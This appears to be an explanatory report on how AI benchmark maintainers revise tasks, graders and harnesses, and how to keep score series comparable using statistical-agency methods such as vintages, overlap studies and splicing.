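# Revising AI evaluation methods while keeping scores comparable and trusted

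## What changes when a scoring rule changes

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a method for scoring how well a model does them. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between models, and safety teams run similar tests, usually called evaluations, to judge whether a model could do something dangerous. Many people also compare scores over time to see how fast AI is improving. This requires a score to mean the same thing from one year to the next, and often it doesn't, because the people who maintain benchmarks keep repairing and replacing parts of them. Government statisticians have long had the same problem with prices, output and employment, because goods change and survey methods improve, but users still want one continuous series.

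In this report, the scoring rule is everything that turns a model's behaviour into a published number. A series is a sequence of scores published over time under one name, which readers treat as a trend.

### One model, two scores

WorkBench is a benchmark of 690 office tasks. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) works in simulated databases, such as a calendar, an inbox and customer records, and a program compares their final state with the correct one. In March 2024 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) found that the benchmark sometimes marked correct work as wrong, and they fixed the faults. To measure how the fixes changed scores, they ran GPT-4 again on both versions, sampling it the same way on each. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one.

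"Resampled" means that GPT-4 made fresh attempts. The paper doesn't report the number of repeats or a margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain an eight-point gain. If attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference between two passes through the 690 tasks is at most about 2.7 points. The fixes changed the wording or answer key of 56 tasks (8%). Including the fixes that let a correct attempt pass brings the total to roughly 90 to 95 tasks (about 14%). Eight points is about 55 tasks, so if the fixes explain the whole gain, GPT-4 must have scored higher on more than half of the affected tasks. Some of the gain may instead have come from the new version's clearer tool descriptions, which the agent reads on every task.

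By June 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the corrected benchmark. How much of the distance from 43% is progress? Write $S(m, r)$ for the score that model $m$ would average over many runs under rule $r$. For an old model and rule (1) and a new model and rule (2),

$$S(m_2,r_2)-S(m_1,r_1)=\big[S(m_2,r_2)-S(m_1,r_2)\big]+\big[S(m_1,r_2)-S(m_1,r_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the model and the second is the change in the rule. The difference between any two published scores also includes noise. For WorkBench, the total change is 54.7 points, from 43% in 2024 to 97.7%. The model accounts for 40.7 points (57 to 97.7) and the corrections for 8 (49 to 57). Styles and Miller do not explain the remaining 6 points, the gap between GPT-4's 43% in 2024 and the 49% it scored when they ran the old benchmark again. In the 2024 test, the model had to write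 its tool calls as free text for a program to parse, and many failures came from bad formatting. The 2026 runs use the typed tool calls that model providers now support. This change is a likely cause of the gap, together with noise. The 40.7 points are an upper limit on real progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training.

The split also depends on which model is held fixed. The corrections raised GPT-4's score by eight points. A very weak model would gain almost nothing, because it would fail the repaired tasks anyway. A strong model would probably lose more than eight points on the faulty version, because it gives more correct answers that a bad key could mark wrong. Adding eight points to every 2024 score would therefore not make the scores comparable.

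Noise is easy to underrate. As Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus showed in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), with 60,000 attempts at a set of software-repair problems called SWE-bench Verified, an agent's score from a single run can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run one happens to pick. With a run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs per agent needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power) is about

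$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

At the median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. If a maintainer runs one model once before a change and once after it, a two-point shift is very weak evidence about the effect of the change.

### The parts of a scoring rule

Seven things can change, and all of them have changed recently somewhere.

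- Task text: one WorkBench prompt always read "more than" although the answer key sometimes assumed "less than". The new prompts match the key.
- Answer key: WorkBench's cutoff for "last N days" was a day off, which shifted the right answer for a handful of email and calendar tasks.
- Task set: Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, dropped eight tasks in its version 4.0.
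- Grader, the code, model or person that marks an attempt as right or wrong: Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, moved three of them to a newer grading model in August. The same release updated a fourth test. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, and the largest rise was 2.7.
- Harness, the software that runs a model on the tasks, with its prompts, tools and limits: Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task a flat limit of eight hours.
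- Weights: in version 5.0 of the index, Artificial Analysis halved the weight of a document-reading test from 10% to 5%.
- Statistical model: in AA-Briefcase, another of the firm's tests, judges compare the work of two models at a time, and a formula turns their verdicts into ratings. Version 1.1 changed only the formula.

Two evaluators can also apply different rules under the same benchmark name at the same time. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, traces the causes, though it represents only its writers' views. Its plainest example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four public code libraries each word the prompt differently, and their default settings for randomness range from none to fairly high. These differences had little effect on the open model gpt-oss, which averaged between 74% and 80% across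 settings, a range within the noise for such a small test.

Switching the harness alone changed agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both 2025 models. OpenAI once ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 problems because of trouble with the machines. The company that serves the model can also distort a score. When Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different providers, some returned cut-off answers or refused requests for exceeding a rate limit, and the test counted these as failures. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it reports a score on its own benchmarking page. It is debatable whether a provider that truncates answers is part of the scoring rule or part of the model, but it affects a comparison of two published scores in the same way as a change of rule.

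The memory and other computing resources available to an agent can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied only these resources, keeping the same Claude model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the most generous. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and left scores within noise. Beyond that, the agent could install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, so it solved problems that it could not solve before. Anthropic advises distrusting leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

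### Why maintainers change the rule

The obvious reason to change a scoring rule is to fix a mistake. Besides the faults in WorkBench, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists a test that accepted only one of two valid file layouts, and a task whose grader required full coverage of 28 items, a requirement missing from the instructions.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows that a single release can combine several reasons for change. Its maintainers repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were saturated, meaning that every current model solved them five times out of five, so they no longer distinguished between models. Two had public solutions, two drew refusals from models, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) also responded to leaks and saturation in version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index. It dropped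 GPQA Diamond as saturated and doubled the share of held-out tests, whose questions or answers stay private, to 40%.

New abilities also force changes. Time limits have to be long enough for models that can usefully work for hours, and WorkBench's old free-text format tested a skill that agents no longer need. Maintainers sometimes have to replace a grader because it is being withdrawn, as Artificial Analysis did for one knowledge test when the grading model's developer was withdrawing that model.

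Keeping a scoring rule fixed also has drawbacks. If a benchmark's answers leak, a score of 80% no longer means what it did, even though the benchmark hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis held back updates for a while in 2026 to keep its index stable through several big model launches. It then concluded that the index was falling behind, and the index went through seven versions between August and November.

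According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), what a maintainer must do with older models depends on whether the input they saw has changed. If the question and its supporting text stay the same and only the answer key or the grader changes, the maintainer can re-grade the saved answers with the new key or grader. If the input changes, the saved answers respond to a different question, so the maintainer has to re-run the models, testing them again from the start.

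### Scores, rankings and rates of progress

A change to a scoring rule can preserve what one user needs from a series of scores while losing what another needs. Someone checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs a given score to keep the same meaning. A buyer mostly cares about how models rank. A forecaster can accept a shift in every score, provided that the rate of progress stays the same.

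On a made-up benchmark of 100 tasks, three successive models solve 40, 50 and 60. If the maintainer deletes 20 easy tasks that all three solve, their scores fall to 25%, 37.5% and 50%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between successive models grows from 10 points to 12.5, so progress looks a quarter faster. WorkBench has a real version of this problem. Between March 2024 and June 2026, its best score rose by about 2.0 points a month if measured from the published 43%, but by 1.5 if measured from GPT-4's 57% on the corrected benchmark. GPT-4 is far behind Claude Fable 5 with either starting score.

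Rankings can change even when scores move only a little. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded saved attempts from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, under newer versions of its grading rules. In the banking tasks, every changed verdict went from fail to pass, but 4 of the 136 pairs of entries still switched order, and one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the airline tasks, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some in each direction. Scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models changed places.

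Some of those reversals matter less than they seem to. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that 12 had more than one model in the leading tier, with too little data to say which was best. If the data never distinguished two models, no information is lost when they swap places. Ranks can also change when scores don't. Arena, which publishes a leaderboard of models, changed its method to give every model a unique rank and show ties only in a separate "rank spread".

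The October 2026 change to the Intelligence Index did more than reorder models with nearly equal scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had entered the index in fourth place a week earlier. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that it lost that place when the index changed. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Both figures may fairly summarize the tests behind them, but a reader who plotted them as a series would see the open models fall far behind within days.

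A later adjustment can make scores comparable again after some changes to a grader, but not others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three grading models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was mostly more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and a formula can largely correct such a shift. But when a new grader weighs the criteria differently, two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores, and a formula that uses only the old score can't predict the difference. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no adjustment to its scores can distinguish those proposals.

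### What statistical agencies do

National statistical agencies routinely revise published figures such as the consumer price index, gross domestic product (GDP) and the unemployment rate. *Revisions Policy for Official Statistics* (Carson, Khawaja and Morrison, 2003), an International Monetary Fund paper, lists eight reasons for revisions. Three concern better source data, as when a full annual survey replaces a monthly sample. Two are regular recalculations, two are improvements in methods or concepts, and one is the correction of errors.

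In this report, a revision is a change to published figures made because the data or the method improved, and a correction is a change made because of a mistake. Official usage is looser. Carson and colleagues count both as revisions, and *Types of Revisions*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, lists detected errors under "unplanned revisions", along with the sudden loss of a data source. The distinction matters for trust because an early GDP estimate can be the best anyone could have made at the time and still need revising, whereas WorkBench's faulty date cutoff was wrong on the day it appeared. Statistical agencies and benchmark maintainers often bundle several changes into one release. Version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index introduced new tests, new weights and corrected answer keys together, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell how much of the change in a model's score came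 from fixing mistakes.

A break in series is a point after which scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Agencies have several ways to avoid or repair one. Splicing joins two series with an adjustment estimated from their overlap, which is the set of periods (or, in AI, models) measured under both rules. Rebasing updates an index's reference period, weights or contents. Chain-linking builds a long index by multiplying short-period changes, each measured with its own weights. Back-casting recalculates past figures under the new method. A vintage is a dataset as it stood when the agency published it on a given date. An anchor is a task or model that stays the same across versions so that their scales can be linked.

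Carson and colleagues suggest that four to six years is a reasonable interval between major changes of statistical method, because users need time to rebuild their own data. Benchmark maintainers cannot wait that long when a test can saturate within months. However, they have the advantage of being able to retest old models. Styles and Miller could still run GPT-4 on both versions of WorkBench, whereas a statistician cannot return to the shops of March 2024 to collect the prices again.

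## Fixed releases and version records

Styles and Miller's retest of GPT-4 was possible only because the old version of WorkBench still existed. If a maintainer overwrites a benchmark's tasks or grader, nobody can measure the effect of the change. A reader who finds two scores for one model also can't tell which version produced which score. Every method for linking old scores to new ones therefore depends on keeping the old version and labelling each score with the version that produced it.

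### Vintages and the official value

Statistical agencies publish many versions of the same figure. By late 2019 Statistics Canada had released seven versions of real GDP for November 2018, which it listed in a table by release date. In *A framework for recording and communicating revisions*, Tebrake (2019) found that the table omits the type of revision, so a user can see that November's figure changed but not whether the change came from late survey returns or a new method. He advises agencies to copy the whole database after each release and to mark the copy with its date, its place in the sequence (first estimate, second, third) and the type of revision behind it. Tebrake worked at the International Monetary Fund and presented the paper to a meeting at the OECD, but it is his own proposal and not an official standard of either body.

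Tebrake gives an invented example in which a country revises its GDP estimate from $100 billion to $110 billion. Of the increase, $5 billion comes from counting more kinds of activity, $1 billion from a new accounting rule, $2 billion from a better method of estimating rents and $2 billion from a new household survey. A user who sees only the total might think the agency had overlooked a tenth of the economy, although half of the increase comes from a wider definition. Tebrake also describes two countries that both report growth of 2.5%, but only one has finished its revisions. Six months later, the other cuts its figure to 2.0%. Equal scores for two AI models can mislead in the same way if one model was tested before a correction to the test and the other after it.

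Once a figure has several published values, people need to know which to quote. The *General Revisions Policy* of Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) requires the office to tell users which values for past periods are the official series. Staff must also permanently keep clearly labelled copies of the data from before and after each revision.

A GDP figure is identified by the period it describes and by its vintage, meaning when that estimate was published. The equivalents for a benchmark score are the model tested and the release of the scoring rule. A benchmark archive is harder to keep because the maintainer has to store software that still runs, whereas a statistical agency stores only numbers. Without working software, nobody can test another model under the old rule.

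### OSWorld 2.0's release manifest

A scoring rule can also drift when nobody edits it. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, sent agents to live websites. Its makers at XLANG Lab checked it four times before release and spent hundreds of hours on maintenance, but still received reports of about 300 issues. Some websites blocked the agents as robots or asked them to solve CAPTCHAs, so an agent could fail a task it would have passed earlier.

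The successor has 108 much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, with a median of about 1.6 hours of work for a skilled person. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, describe how they host their own versions of 31 web services, which change only when the team changes them. They define each official release by a manifest, a short file that lists the exact version of every part:

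- Task tag: a tag is a name for one saved state of a set of files. This one identifies the version of the task dataset.
- Website tag: the version of the code behind the 31 sites, where a redesigned form could make a task easier or harder.
- Code tag: the version of the OSWorld software itself.
- Task hashes: a hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file gives a different string. Whoever controls a repository can usually move a tag to other files, so hashes let outsiders check that they have the right tasks.
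- Machine images: the Ubuntu Linux systems on which the tests start, with a separate definition for each cloud provider.

To correct a release, the team creates a new one with new tags and a new manifest, and leaves the original unchanged. Each run records its release, tags, provider, machine image and verification status, which separates official results from test runs on somebody's own machine. Yuan and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one release. Their own results come from v2026.06.24.

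These five items don't cover the whole scoring rule, which also includes the step limit (150, 300 or 500) and the grading model. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's partial score (credit for the checkpoints it reached) was 20.3% at 150 steps, 39.8% at 300 and 49.1% at 500, with the same reasoning and tool settings. The grading model decides about 12% of the total score. The code tag may fix a default step limit and grader, but a reader comparing two rows needs to see them.

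### Labels that go missing

OSWorld 2.0's maintainers published a second release, v2026.08.08, that changed tasks and grading. The tracking site Steel.dev now ranks results from both releases in one column. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first with a partial score of 77.9%, from a run on the August release for which Anthropic modified the tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% comes from a subset of the August tasks that works offline. Steel.dev could not identify the release used for one Alibaba model's score. It explains these differences in a note on each row and calls release mixing "the main trap".

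Yutori, which sells a competing agent, ranks the same 77.9% and 72.6% in a table with no column for the release. These two runs can't establish that Fable 5.1 is better than Astra, though it may well be. Yutori also noted in early September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, so readers who wanted newer results had to rely on tables like these.

Steel.dev lists a partial score of 68.31% for a run of Claude Opus 5 by Snorkel AI, a company that helped to write the benchmark. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page gives 77.67% for the same model, effort level and tool setting. A new release, a different grader or a repeat run could explain the nine-point difference, but the published tables don't show which, and Snorkel's table also has no column for the release. The original OSWorld has a similar problem with its task set, because Inspect Evals' *OSWorld*,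 a version for another harness, supports only 246 of the 369 tasks.

A shared format for results could keep each score together with its version label. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Every Eval Ever* and have built a public database around it. Each record covers who produced the score, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the metric. It can also include the model's answer to every question. Each run gets its own arbitrary ID, because two runs with the same recorded settings may still differ in unrecorded ways.

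Contributors can't edit a record once the database has accepted it, so they report mistakes through explicit corrections and retractions. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both results. For example, it holds two scores for LLaMA 65B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, from different harnesses. Keeping both is right for an archive, but unlike the CSO's policy, it leaves readers to choose between them.

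A format can't supply facts that evaluators never published. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, only 2% of the records included the platform that served the model, and less than 25% included the temperature (the randomness setting). The database accepts incomplete records and marks the gaps, so readers at least know not to assume that the settings matched.

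### DeepFact's changing answer key

Corrections are the exception in OSWorld 2.0, but in *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark whose answers they expect to keep changing. The benchmark tests programs that check the facts in long, AI-written research reports. Each claim has a verdict (supported, inconclusive or contradictory) and a written rationale. If a program reaches a different verdict, it submits that verdict with evidence. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another AI agent, decides which rationale is better. Accepted changes go into the next version, and the program receives its score only after that.

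The team chose this design because experts made so many mistakes. The team asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. After four rounds of auditing the agents' proposals, they reached 90.9%, though part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again.

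The maintenance policy requires a changelog of accepted revisions and a version number on every result. To compare results over time, researchers must either use a frozen version or re-score older programs' saved outputs under one stated version. Once AI agents have changed about 5% of the verdicts, people recheck the benchmark.

Re-scoring is essential here because an accepted challenge replaces the existing verdict with the challenger's own. A program's score can therefore only rise in its own round, while the same changes may raise or lower another program's score. The process also misses any error that the program shares with the answer key, because the program raises no challenge and nobody audits that verdict.

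Readers can judge whether a change was justified from DeepFact's rationales, but not from OSWorld 2.0's tags and hashes. OSWorld 2.0 controls the environment more strictly, whereas DeepFact's fact-checker searches the live web. Running it again next year could therefore turn up different evidence even on a frozen version, a problem that saved outputs avoid.

### When two scores are comparable

Two scores from one release may still measure different things. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for comparing them directly. Both scores must answer the same question, and evaluators must define what is being compared in the same way and treat everything outside that definition in compatible ways.

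Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same harness, the gap is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each developer built its own harness, the scores compare complete agents (model plus harness), and the better model may be part of the lower-scoring agent. On OSWorld 2.0, Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 in its own harness and Google tested Gemini 4 Argon in another, so their scores would compare agents even if everything else matched. Comparable scores also require the same task set, method of scoring and averaging, and treatment of uncertainty.

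Zhu and colleagues advise testing some of the same models or agents under both versions when a benchmark changes, on the same tasks where possible. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, the maintainer can present the two versions as a linked series, with the versions marked and the evidence published. Otherwise they are separate series. The paper gives no threshold for "about the same". Adding new results to an old ranking without this test assumes that the change affected every model equally, which was not the case in Liu's re-grading of τ²-bench.

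### Freezing or revising

A stricter policy, which avoids all this testing, is never to change a published benchmark and to release anything different under a new name. Old and new scores then stay comparable as long as the environment doesn't change. Nobody can suspect the maintainer of adjusting the rule to suit a particular model, and nobody combines two series of scores by accident. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Malicious SkillBench*. They froze a collection of 9,740 add-ons for AI agents, some malicious, and recorded a source revision and hashes for every item. They excluded items from the main test if sources disagreed about whether the items were malicious.

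OSWorld 2.0 shows why giving a revised benchmark a new name can help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the original, but completes only 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks. Plotted on one line, those scores would look like a sharp drop in performance. Epoch AI lists the two as separate benchmarks, which is sensible because "2.0" looks like an ordinary upgrade.

A frozen benchmark keeps its known errors. If WorkBench had been frozen, it would still be marking correct answers wrong. Huang and colleagues found a worse case in ExpertQA, an older set of answers that experts had labelled sentence by sentence. Their fact-checker disagreed with 90 of 200 sampled labels. Experts then re-examined 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the fact-checker on 28. Anyone who scores a fact-checker against the frozen labels will count many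 correct verdicts as mistakes.

A frozen test also stays in use after it stops being informative. Yuan and colleagues argue that high scores on OSWorld-Verified overstate progress because its tasks are short and narrow. Other things that affect scores can also change while a test's files stay frozen, as the websites used in the original OSWorld did.

Maintainers can avoid much of this dispute by freezing each release and publishing revisions as new releases, as both OSWorld 2.0 and DeepFact do. A new version number is enough for a repaired answer key. A new name makes sense when the benchmark starts to measure something else, as when OSWorld's median task grew from two minutes of human work to 1.6 hours. The case for freezing is strongest when retesting is too expensive. Steel.dev puts one run of Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 at about $3,870. At that price, three runs each for five older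 models would cost about $58,000, and without those runs a new release would start with no scores for older models.

### A minimal version label

The row below comes from the leaderboard for DeskBench, an invented benchmark. The maintainer had corrected nine answer keys and re-graded the saved attempts.

| Column | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A, September 2026 version, through its developer's service | Treating two versions or two providers as one model |
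| What the row ranks | The model, in the maintainer's harness | Crediting a model with the harness's work |
| Score | 61.3%, mean of 5 runs, standard error 0.9 | Reading noise as a difference |
| Release | DeskBench v2026.10.05 | Mixing releases |
| Tasks | All 240 | Comparing a subset with the full set |
| Harness and limits | Version 3.2, 300 steps, no retries | Comparing 150 steps with 500 |
| Grader | Automatic tests; Judge B, August 2026 version, for 30 tasks | Mistaking a stricter grader for a weaker model |
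| Run | Record 7f3a, by the maintainer, 20 September 2026; re-graded 5 October | Taking a developer's own result for an independent one |
| Status | Official; replaces 58.9% under v2026.07.01 | Quoting an outdated score |

Few people will copy nine fields into a press release or chart. A short form such as "61.3%, DeskBench v2026.10.05, record 7f3a" lets readers look up the rest, as long as the maintainer never reuses a release name or record number. The old 58.9% score should stay online under its own label, since articles written before October will still quote it.

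## Running the old and new rules side by side

If the old release of a benchmark still runs, its maintainer can measure the effect of a change directly with an overlap study, which tests the same models under both the old and new rules. If the models' scores shift consistently, the maintainer can estimate an adjustment for models that have only an old score. Otherwise, the maintainer should declare a break in the series. Styles and Miller retested only GPT-4 on both versions of WorkBench, so they could measure its eight-point gain but not whether other models would gain as much.

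### Planning the study

Statistical offices make similar comparisons before they change a survey. *Quality procedures for survey transitions* (van den Brakel, Smith and Compton, 2008) advises them to decide in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting, the sample size and the method of analysis. The new design should also be final before the comparison starts, because there is often no time or money for a second comparison if the results lead to further changes.

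For an AI benchmark, the steps are:

1. Freeze both versions of the scoring rule and choose the models. They should cover the range of scores, come from several developers and include the strongest model available.
2. Work out how many runs each model needs (nine under each rule for a two-point shift, at typical run-to-run noise).
3. Run both versions in the same weeks, through the same provider, on the same machines and with the same policy on retries.
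4. Calculate the shift and its standard error for each model, and test whether the shifts agree.
5. Publish every model's result, with either an adjustment or a declared break.

The fourth step needs more data than the others. The difference between two models' shifts has twice the variance of one shift, so detecting a two-point difference takes 18 runs of each model under each rule. Survey planners have the same difficulty with subgroups. A 2007 census test in England and Wales covered 100,000 households, which was still too few to detect a two-point difference separately in each of five groups at the standard its planners had set.

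These runs can be expensive. At Steel.dev's price for OSWorld 2.0, testing five models nine times under each rule would cost about $350,000. A maintainer who has changed only some tasks can save most of the money by running only those tasks, because the unchanged ones can't contribute to the shift in scores. For WorkBench, this would measure the effect of the task and grading fixes, but not of the new tool descriptions, which affect every task.

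Re-grading saved attempts, which needs no new runs, also helps when a release changes both the harness and the grader. The maintainer runs the models once in each harness and marks both sets of attempts with both graders. The four resulting scores separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the grader. Without this, the maintainer can measure only the combined effect. For example, a new Dutch crime survey in 2005 changed the questionnaire, the target population and the interview method at the same time. Statisticians compared it with the old police survey but could estimate only the net effect of all the changes.

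That comparison was still useful because it showed that public satisfaction with the police differed by about 10% between the two surveys. One of the ministries using the figures kept the old survey going in 2006 partly for that reason. The new survey also replaced a second one, which had stopped at the end of 2004 to save money. That survey did not overlap with the new one, so the statisticians had to use forecasts of what it would have found. The maintainer of an AI evaluation loses this overlap too when a developer withdraws an old model. If two versions of the evaluation share some tasks but no AI model has taken both, the maintainer needs a different method, such as an item-response model, which estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of AI models together.

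Zhu and colleagues add that an overlap study of complete agents can't justify a claim about the models inside them.

### Why to use the same tasks

Tasks vary greatly in difficulty. If a maintainer tests the old rule on one set of tasks and the new rule on another, the scores may differ because one set is easier. Using the same tasks under both rules removes this source of error.

Let $x_i$ be a model's result on task $i$ under the old rule and $y_i$ its result under the new rule. Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, or the share of passes if there are several attempts. For $n$ tasks, the estimated shift and its standard error are

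$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},\qquad s_d^2=s_x^2+s_y^2-2\rho\,s_x s_y,$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the results across tasks and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A task that is hard under one rule is usually hard under the other, so $\rho$ is high and the last term cancels much of the variance. With separate sets of tasks, $\rho$ is zero.

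Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks under the old rule and 320 of 500 under the new one, a rise of four percentage points. If each rule is run on a separate set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the rise could easily be chance. If both rules are instead run on the same 500 tasks, and 35 results change from fail to pass while 15 change from pass to fail, the correlation between the old and new results is 0.79. The standard error then falls to 1.4 points, and the rise is almost three standard errors. The maintainer would need about 2,400 tasks under each rule to reach that precision with separate sets.

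Some of those 50 changed results may be due to randomness in the model's new attempts. Repeating the runs reduces this noise, and re-grading saved attempts avoids it.

A model can attempt the same task under the old and new rules with no memory of the first attempt. Survey statisticians can rarely compare two questionnaires on the same subject this way, because answering the first affects how a household answers the second.

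### The 1994 redesign of the US unemployment survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS) covers about 60,000 American households a month and provides the official unemployment rate. In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau introduced a new questionnaire and replaced paper forms with laptops. The old questionnaire had barely changed since 1967. Interviewers using it were supposed to ask a respondent who appeared to be a homemaker whether she had spent most of the previous week "keeping house or something else". The new questionnaire asks everyone whether they did any work for pay.

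To measure the effect in advance, the two agencies used the new questionnaire in a parallel survey of about 12,000 households a month from July 1992 to December 1993. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb compared the 1993 results in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*. Unemployment averaged 7.3% in the parallel survey and 6.8% in the official one. The difference of 0.5 points had a 90% sampling error of only 0.2 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later allowed for other design differences, including new population weights, and put the expected increase at 0.56 points.

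In January 1994 the agencies switched the official survey to the new questionnaire and, until May, gave the old one to the parallel survey's households. The parallel survey still showed a higher unemployment rate than the official survey, though it should have shown a lower one if the new questionnaire raised measured unemployment. Something about the parallel survey was raising its rate whichever questionnaire the interviewers used.

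Polivka and Miller (1994), in *The CPS After the Redesign*, used the swap to separate the two effects. Let $m$ be the effect of the new method and $\lambda$ the effect of being in the parallel survey. The gap between the surveys (parallel minus official) should be $\lambda+m$ before the swap and $\lambda-m$ after it. In simplified form,

$$m=\frac{D_{\text{before}}-D_{\text{after}}}{2},\qquad \lambda=\frac{D_{\text{before}}+D_{\text{after}}}{2}.$$

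Their full model, which also allowed for correlation between months, reduced the estimated effect of the redesign from half a point to $m=0.079$ points and gave $\lambda=0.41$. With a standard error of 0.076, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate estimate from payroll and unemployment-insurance data also put the effect of the new methods and weights at about 0.08 points.

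Field supervisors suggested that the parallel survey's rate was higher because its interviewers had fewer cases each, and so had more time to pursue households that didn't respond at first. Its supervisors also had more time to deal with problems.

The revised estimate depends on the assumption that each method worked the same way before and after the swap. This is open to question because 88% of the parallel survey's households in January 1994 had already answered the new questionnaire. Polivka and Miller replied that if this experience had affected their answers, the gap between the surveys should have shrunk or reversed over the following months, which it didn't. They also estimated a model with a weaker assumption, but its standard errors were too large to be useful.

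The first estimate failed despite a large sample and a small margin of error, because that margin covered only sampling error. A benchmark maintainer could make the same mistake by comparing archived scores under the old rule with new runs handled more carefully, for example by repeating attempts that crashed. The maintainer could then mistake the effect of the extra care for an effect of the new rule. The simplest protection is to put the attempts under both rules in one queue, in random order.

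Statistics Netherlands also ran its old and new designs side by side when it redesigned its National Travel Survey in 1998. It randomly divided each month's sample of addresses between the two designs, at first sending 13,000 to the old one and 1,650 to the new. In the second half of the year it gradually reversed those numbers. The overlap let the office measure the redesign's effect and gave the field staff time to learn the new procedure before the office depended on it.

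The American redesign had a small effect overall but larger effects within some groups. The new method raised the measured unemployment rate of people aged 65 and over by 1.52 percentage points, when their rate in 1993 had been 3.2%. It raised the measured share of women in work by 0.84 points and lowered the share of men by 0.25. A benchmark's average score can likewise stay the same while scores for particular models or kinds of task change.

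### Three ways to splice

Once an overlap study has measured the shift, a maintainer can use it to estimate a new score for a model that has only an old one. Suppose $k$ models have an old score $x_j$ and a new score $y_j$, written as proportions. For another model with old score $x$, the three usual splices are

$$\text{additive:}\quad \hat y=x+a,\qquad a=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-x_j)$$

$$\text{ratio:}\quad \hat y=bx,\qquad b=\frac{\sum_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j}$$

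$$\text{log-odds:}\quad \operatorname{logit}(\hat y)=\operatorname{logit}(x)+c,\qquad c=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[\operatorname{logit}(y_j)-\operatorname{logit}(x_j)\big],$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The odds of a pass, $p/(1-p)$, are 1 at a score of 50% and 4 at 80%. The log-odds splice multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, $e^c$.

In this invented example, three models have scores under both rules:

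| Model | Old score | New score | Points gained | New ÷ old | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| B | 60% | 68% | 8 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| C | 80% | 85% | 5 | 1.06 | 1.42 |

A fourth model, D, has only an old score of 96%. The average gain is 7.7 points, so the additive splice gives D about 104%. The ratio of the totals is 203/180, or 1.128, so the ratio splice gives about 108%. Both estimates are impossible. For the log-odds splice, $c$ is 0.367, which multiplies D's odds by 1.44, from 24 to 34.7, and gives an estimated score of about 97%.

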